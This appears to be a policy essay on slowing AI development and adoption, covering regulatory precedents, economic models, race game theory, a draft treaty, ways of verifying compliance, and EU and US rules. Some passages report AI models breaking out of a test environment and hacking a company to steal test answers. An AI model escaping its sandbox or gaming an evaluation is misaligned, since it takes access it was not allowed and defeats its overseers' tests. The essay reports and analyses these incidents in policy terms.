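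Regulation was probably one of several causes, and it did the most damage when combined with high interest rates and poor management. The nuclear case shows that a country can leave a useful technology mostly unbuilt for 45 years without banning it. It is weaker evidence that rules alone can block a technology that offers a large economic gain, because cheaper construction would have helped but would not have made electricity almost free. Around 2021, an American reactor whose owners had already paid off its construction cost about $29 per megawatt-hour to run, while a comparable gas plant cost $28.

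China has started building most of the world's new nuclear reactors in recent years, but for a long time this competition did not persuade Americans to build more. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, so regulation may be starting to loosen.

### Genetically modified crops

Regulation has kept most genetically modified (GM) crops out of European fields for more than two decades, even though farmers in competing countries grow them widely. American farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and within two decades these varieties covered about nine tenths of US soybean and maize land. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the ruling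 hardly changed what European farmers grew. They still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let its members ban even approved GM crops from their own fields, and more than half did.

Europe has restricted growing GM crops much more than using them. Its farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported soy a year, most of it genetically modified. A ban on those imports would have raised the price of meat, while the ban on cultivation had little noticeable effect on most Europeans.

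Brazil's restrictions on GM soybeans failed. A court blocked the crop in the late 1990s, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina and planted it. The government legalised the sale of their harvest in 2003, and a permanent law followed in 2005. Brazilian growers competed with Argentines and Americans in the same export market, and they could see how much their neighbours were saving on weed control. Exposure to competition seems to have mattered more than how strict the rules were.

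### Does a larger payoff make AI different?

Critics can accept both histories but deny that they apply to AI. Cheap power and weed-resistant soy were worth at most a few per cent of national income, whereas AI might multiply it. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the comparison with nuclear energy for that reason. Voters elsewhere could also look at Shulman's regulatory haven and see what they were missing.

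AI Impacts answers that officials do not know AI will bring such gains, only that someone is promising them, and that promoters of earlier technologies also made large promises. This reply has weakened since 2023 because people can now try the products themselves, but a working coding assistant does not prove that incomes will rise a hundredfold.

Much of the work these rules protect faces little foreign competition. A hospital in Ohio does not lose patients to one in Abu Dhabi that uses AI doctors, and no foreign court can take over an American divorce. Lawyers, teachers and civil servants mostly don't have to match foreign competitors' costs, as Brazil's soy farmers did. Rules in these fields could therefore survive for decades even while the same country used AI freely in software and manufacturing. They would be hardest to keep if the gap in living standards with other countries became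 obvious, or if patients could use foreign AI doctors online.

AI Impacts goes further, arguing that regulation could also stop the development of AI. It argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and that when regulation crushes one of these clusters, the work usually doesn't move abroad. American nuclear rules seem to have slowed research worldwide, since countries still build reactor types developed before 1970. AI Impacts also expects that money and talent would leave the field during a long pause, slowing the algorithmic progress that would otherwise make limits on computing power obsolete.

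Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with this part. They think the core techniques are too widely known to contain, and that rival states can match the most capable models within months. The United States and China both have strong developers, so rules in one country would not stop development in the other. Even AI Impacts draws most of its historical support from pauses of about 50 years. It cites Matthew Barnett, who had argued that a regulatory ratchet might delay AI research for that long. By 2025 Barnett had co-written *The future of AI is already written*, which calls the full automation of labour inevitable.

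The case for delay is therefore much stronger for adoption in licensed civilian work than for development. It may not apply to armies, since Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. A defence ministry has its own procurement rules, but fear of a rival gives it a reason to waive them, and no bar association or medical board can stop it from using an AI system.

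## The case that rival states can agree to slow down

A government might want AI to spread slowly even if it expects to benefit from the technology. Some harms may take years to appear, and by then schools, banks or power companies may be unable to go back to working without AI. Waiting gives a society time to discover these harms before it depends on AI. But a government that waits alone gives its rivals a head start. The case for a joint slowdown therefore depends on how much waiting is worth and whether rivals could trust one another to wait.

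### What a society gains by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) works out how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new one will cause a disaster. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage, and some cannot switch back.

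Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Their estimate of the probability, μ, falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. A sector should switch once the damage it risks, as a multiple of what the new technology produces, is below a threshold L:

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)]

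Here gN and gO are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. q is the new technology's lead over the old one on a logarithmic scale, and α measures how well the new technology suits the work. The threshold rises as μ falls, so sectors switch in order from safest to most dangerous.

In the economists' example the old technology grows by 2% a year and society discounts the future at 4%. People start with a 20% estimate of disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The formula then gives the share of sectors that should have switched by each date:

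| Years since the start | Estimated chance of disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Ideally, adoption is gradual, starting slowly and then speeding up. At 2.6% growth, no sector should switch for the first 18 years. Surprisingly, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because a few years' delay loses little compared with such large future benefits.

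This result depends heavily on the discount rate. The model works only if society discounts the future faster than the technology grows, so it cannot describe the 30% growth that Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind unless people value next year's income about a quarter less than this year's. The model also contains only one society, so no rival can gain while that society delays. It assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so Acemoglu and Lensman make a case for slower adoption while development continues at the same pace.

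They also find that firms left to themselves switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax the use of AI most heavily where firms ignore the most harm, or ban it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

### Harms that appear only in use

The economist Joshua Gans objects that a society may learn very little just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he distinguishes learning in a laboratory from learning by doing. Researchers can test a drug before anyone sells it, but they can't easily test how AI help across a whole school system affects students' motivation. If such harms appear only in use, a society learns nothing about them by delaying adoption.

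A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows why this can favour speed. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each. Adopting it for one period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 on average, so a government that considered only that period would refuse.

But full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws it. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. Adding this to the expected loss of 0.2 in the first period gives −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the government should adopt AI at once. If nobody can reverse the decision, there is also a 30% chance of a net loss of 3 in the second period, which lowers the expected total by 0.9 to −0.4.

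Gans concludes that learning by doing favours faster adoption whenever adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic government more cautious, but can still lead a pessimistic one to allow some early use.

Which kind of learning applies probably depends on the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI learned of the danger before the public had adopted that model, but only because the models attacked a real company. Gans's argument is more convincing for harms to schools and jobs. Together, the two arguments favour going slowly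 with new frontier models while continuing to use and study existing ones, and most of the 2026 proposals take roughly that form.

### Why each state races

Even if both governments prefer a slower pace, each has a reason to cheat. Suppose two states each choose whether to slow development or race, and the numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the state choosing.

| Its own choice | If the other state slows | If the other state races |
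|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each state gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other state does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to companies as well as countries.

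An agreement can deter cheating if the other state responds to it. Suppose inspectors detect a secret race with probability p, and the other state then races too. The cheater gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. An honest state gets 3, so the agreement holds when p is at least 1/3.

The minimum p rises with the payoff from racing alone. It is one in three when that payoff is 4, and (w − 3) / (w − 1) when the payoff is w. That is 78% for a payoff of 10 and 98% for a payoff of 100. The enormous gains that Erdil, Besiroglu and Shulman expect from AI would therefore make a treaty harder to keep, just as they would a national ban.

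Inspectors also have to catch cheating quickly. If a cheater is far enough ahead when caught that it still gets 2, p must be at least 1/2 to deter cheating. If it still gets 3, even certain detection leaves it no worse off than an honest state. False alarms also reduce the benefit of honesty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten, and the race then resumes, an honest state gets only 2.8 on average and p must be at least 0.4.

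### When a race endangers both sides

These payoffs leave out the danger from AI itself. Suppose a disaster would lower each state's payoff by 20, whoever caused it, and that its probability is 10% if one state races and 12% if both do. Each state's expected loss is then 2 with one racer and 2.4 with two.

| Its own choice | If the other state slows | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | −2 |
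| Race | 2 | −1.4 |

A state that believes these numbers has no reason to cheat if its partner slows down, since racing would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2. But if it expects the other to race, it will race too. It is now stable for both states to slow down or for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each government expects of the other. Inspectors would still be useful, mainly to reassure each state that the other is slowing down.

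The two governments also have to agree about the danger. With a loss of 20, racing against a partner that slows is the better choice only when the risk is below 5%. A leader who puts the risk at 1% still expects 3.8 from racing. But if a second racer would raise the risk from 10% to 20%, joining the race would bring −3 and holding back −2, so a government that believed this would slow down even if the other raced. Evidence about how dangerous frontier models are could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection.

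*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race among several teams. Each team can give up safety for speed, and disaster is more likely the less safety the winner has kept. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to give up safety.

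That finding complicates the case for openness. Inspectors who confirm that a state is keeping its promises make racing less attractive. But if they also reveal how close the two sides are, they could make any later race more reckless.

### What companies and their staff proposed in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned in *When AI builds itself* of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The company had not reached that point, but its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its codebase in May. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because another would take the lead.

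Employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

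The statement had 1,134 signatures that evening, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. By early August the count was 1,324, according to Simon Willison's weblog. A tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* put the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

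The statement's mild wording helped it attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, criticized it for "softpedaling" a threat to human survival. Mowshowitz agreed that the danger was greater than the statement suggested, but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded version.

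Amodei himself soon went further, with the September call for a slowdown that Musk and Altman supported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI safer. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
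2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed laws including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He therefore supports much less than a pause, and he has never asked businesses to use less of the AI they already have.

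### A draft treaty and two diplomatic appeals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. An executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the agreement, which could last for decades, until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe.

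The draft sorts training runs by the computing they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The coalition would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, and would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep it in a monitored facility. It could use export controls and sanctions against states that refused, and eventually disrupt their projects by other means.

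Scher and colleagues want nearly every country in the agreement because developers in countries left out could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The two-state game therefore describes the first couple of years fairly well, but after that other countries would have to be brought in or held back. The draft's supporters admit that no government is ready to sign it and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building.

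Two appeals in November 2026 showed how far diplomacy had come, though neither would have stopped any training runs. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

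### How China has responded

Chinese officials have been more willing to discuss cooperation on AI than a slowdown. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help both sides tell an accident from an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either may build. China's State Council is still promoting the rapid spread of AI at home.

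Some Chinese academics distrust the American proposals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June report. The article also presented the report as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause, although Anthropic had asked for the means to do so later. Readers in Beijing could easily conclude that a leading American company wanted its competitors to stop.

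Anthropic's work for the American government gives them another reason for suspicion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the June report arguably the most important development that month. But it also mentioned reports that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Within days of the June report, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models.

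States usually negotiate arms control with countries they distrust, so suspicion need not prevent a deal between the United States and China. Because of that suspicion, though, China would want to check American laboratories for itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

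### What inspectors would have to check

Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, but a picture of a data centre won't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to conceal than silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. Governments have verified complicated agreements before, such as the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but the necessary trust and verification systems took decades to build.

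Scher and colleagues would start with the chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, so the coalition would combine sales records with intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblower reports and surprise inspections. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but a hidden stockpile would still be dangerous if it were large enough to train a banned model.

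Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually report this. Until then they want inspectors to have continuous physical access. The United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and both would worry about spies.

A gentler method is to audit a company's computing like its accounts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload and publish how much of their compute goes into making models more capable. It concedes that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to game it, but estimates that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a firm with a million chips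 might still misreport how it used 60,000 of them. That could be tolerable in an agreement to slow down, but not in one that bans large training runs.

Secrecy has already limited what outside evaluators can publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

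An American evaluator faced these limits even with the company's cooperation, so a foreign inspector would face worse ones. A treaty body could, however, publish a verdict and keep the evidence confidential. This would also avoid some of the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in letting rivals know one another's progress in detail. But the other government would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement, which is difficult if the evidence is ambiguous.

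### Why better algorithms weaken limits on compute

The steady fall in the compute needed for training, which Erdil and Besiroglu pointed to, would undermine even perfect chip inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. After about two and a half years, one chip could do training that takes 16 today, so the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would soon be far too high. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

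Recent experience at Anthropic suggests this is already a practical problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to models' gains in ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty that capped training at 10^26 operations from the start of the year would have allowed those models.

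Chips still matter. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so restricting chips may slow algorithmic progress too. But a government could not rely on a fixed threshold alone. It would have to keep lowering the threshold, restrict research, or measure the models themselves.

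The draft treaty restricts research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They recognise that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the scheme, because inspectors couldn't detect a researcher's new idea through electricity use, as they could a data centre.

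OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested setting limits on a model's "loss" instead. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree on levels of loss and promise not to go below each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. These limits would apply whether a model improved through more chips or better algorithms, which removes the main weakness of a compute threshold.

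Kaplan is eager to cooperate on such measures and published Anthropic's figures, but he warns of drawbacks. Loss does not measure progress in the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. A laboratory that had reached the agreed limit could therefore keep making its models more capable in that stage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three further indicators: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Using several measures would make evasion harder but would also cause more disputes about what counts as a violation.

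### Objections to an agreement

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Its alternatives include an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Defenders of a treaty can answer that training frontier models still requires large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. This answer works for now, but it weakens each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues say their own plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today but might not be later.

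A freeze would also affect the leader and the follower differently. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China and to keep its controls on chip exports. Beijing could see this as an offer to remain permanently in second place. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their treaty. If each side expects a slowdown to favour the other, they may fail to agree even when both would be better off than in a race. The payoffs of 3 and 3 in the simple game apply only if the two states have already settled who would gain more from a slowdown.

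In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A leader gains if everyone else slows down. This is a good reason to leave the rules to governments, and the employees ask in their statement for a government to take charge. It is a weaker reason to reject a slowdown, because staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta also want to make one possible, even though their companies are trying to catch up with Anthropic.

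Investors have a lot to lose as well. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the value of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A president who signed a treaty might have to explain a crash long before anyone could show that the treaty had prevented a disaster. But how much investors would lose depends on what the treaty slows. A ban on larger training runs would hurt chipmakers most, while companies that sell access to existing models could keep earning money from them.

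Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence first might gain power nobody could check. That reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is near. Anyone who expects AI to remain a normal technology would see the treaty as creating a large surveillance system to prevent something unlikely.

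### What a slowdown would do to adoption

An agreement of this kind would slow the development of new models much more directly than the use of existing ones, and at first it could speed up adoption. The draft treaty lets people keep using today's AI and makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen, a company spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable if there is no slowdown. Under a slowdown, it spends 20% on making models more capable and 51% on serving customers. More compute for customers would tend to lower prices and shorten queues. Mowshowitz likewise expects that if laboratories moved resources from raw capability to safety, they would sell more AI and it would spread further.

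Anthropic thinks that even if models stopped improving, they would still bring major changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use them. A limit on frontier training would hardly affect a hospital that is still testing a three-year-old diagnostic system.

The effect on more advanced AI would be different, because people can't adopt a model until it has been built. If states delayed development by two years, adoption of later models would probably start about two years late and then follow its usual course. If they banned superintelligence for decades, the ban would restrain its adoption for as long as it held, even while the use of ordinary AI approached its limit.

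States have shown much less interest in limiting one another's adoption directly. Verifying such a limit would mean inspecting millions of offices instead of a few hundred data centres, and a government has little to fear from a rival's accountants using AI. Military adoption is the exception, because a rival's use of AI there is itself the threat, but it would also be the hardest to inspect. An inspector who confirms that a chip is only running an existing model still cannot tell whether the model is planning a delivery route or an air strike.

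## How competition has changed AI rules in Europe, the United States and China

So far, international competition seems to have delayed and loosened AI rules more than it has removed them, and it isn't the only reason for the delays. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, Colorado has replaced a strict law with a milder one, and the White House has tried to override state AI laws. Yet the EU, the United States and China each have more binding AI rules in force than at the start of 2024.

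### The EU's tiers and timetable

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, and to those that import, distribute or use it there, as the law firm Cooley explains. It sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet the Act's requirements. Makers of chatbots and image generators mostly have to disclose that AI is involved, for example by letting people know they are talking to a machine. Makers of spam filters have almost no duties under the Act. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate obligations.

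In July 2026 EU lawmakers made their first substantial changes to the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July and left the timetable like this:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
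| Disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that older generative systems have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Bans on AI-made sexual abuse images | None planned | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, one of the listed high-risk uses, has 16 more months before the Act's duties for those uses apply, but must still obey data protection and discrimination law.

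If a company puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the December 2027 deadline, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before then. It will help makers of stable products more than those who rebuild their systems every few months.

The amendment also made some permanent cuts. Companies now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machinery, which will follow the EU's machinery law instead, with comparable safety requirements due by August 2028.

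The EU became stricter on other matters. New bans cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The bans also apply to general image generators if users can predictably produce such images and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the main changes. The office now has sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect premises and impose fines.

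### Missing standards or fear of falling behind?

The EU's official reason for the delay is that the rules weren't ready to apply. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, without saying how to measure it. Technical standards are meant to provide such details, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. But Europe's standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and some governments were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. The EU says in the amendment's preamble that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected.

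In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules endangered Europe's ability to compete in AI. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay as part of a package of measures to simplify digital law.

If the standards had arrived on time, the EU would have had much less reason to postpone the high-risk duties. But late standards cannot explain why it permanently weakened the training duty or moved machinery out of most of the Act. The preamble mentions competitiveness when it discusses lower costs for firms that must obey several product laws, but not when it explains the new dates.

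The form of the delay is harder to explain by missing standards alone. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they give companies the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Missing standards were probably the main cause of the postponement, and worry about competitiveness made it easier to pass. If the EU postpones the duties again in 2027 even though the standards are finished, competition will be the better explanation.

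### Europe's first enforcement test

The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply, but it has begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of these models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue.

Its first targets may be two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission asked them about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing their replies.

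The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such cases. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If the defence succeeds, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over the laboratories that make them.

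### American states and the federal government

Congress has passed no general AI law, so most binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing than that, so the law may not cover some frontier models.

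In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made them liable for some disasters. The law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. California therefore regulates AI more than it did in 2024, but less than its legislature wanted. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

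Other states regulate the use of AI. Illinois forbids companies from offering therapy by AI alone, and requires employers to tell workers when AI influences decisions such as hiring. Texas bans AI built to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Since August 2026, Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, which makes intimate images of people from ordinary photographs. The penalties are $500,000 per violation.

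The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption), but the president can't create such a law alone. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that the administration lacks the power to override state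 law by itself.

However, pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any judge ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis was already worried about the effect on the technology industry when he signed the original law.

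Minnesota kept its ban on "nudify" technology. xAI sued again, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed. The EU banned similar technology the same year, which suggests that governments can still tighten rules when the forbidden product has little economic or military value.

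### What Congress might do

Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive of state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have banned for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state requirements for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI.

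In November Trahan proposed to go further and make the federal rules a floor, so that California could keep any law that protected people better than the federal one. A federal ceiling would prevent the state from going beyond the national standard, however weak that was.

The FRONTIER Act would also give a cabinet secretary emergency power to restrict a frontier model that threatened imminent catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Its sponsors present the bill as a way to protect the public and keep the United States ahead. Rivalry with China can therefore be used to argue for a single set of rules as well as for none.

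The bill went to committee in July and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

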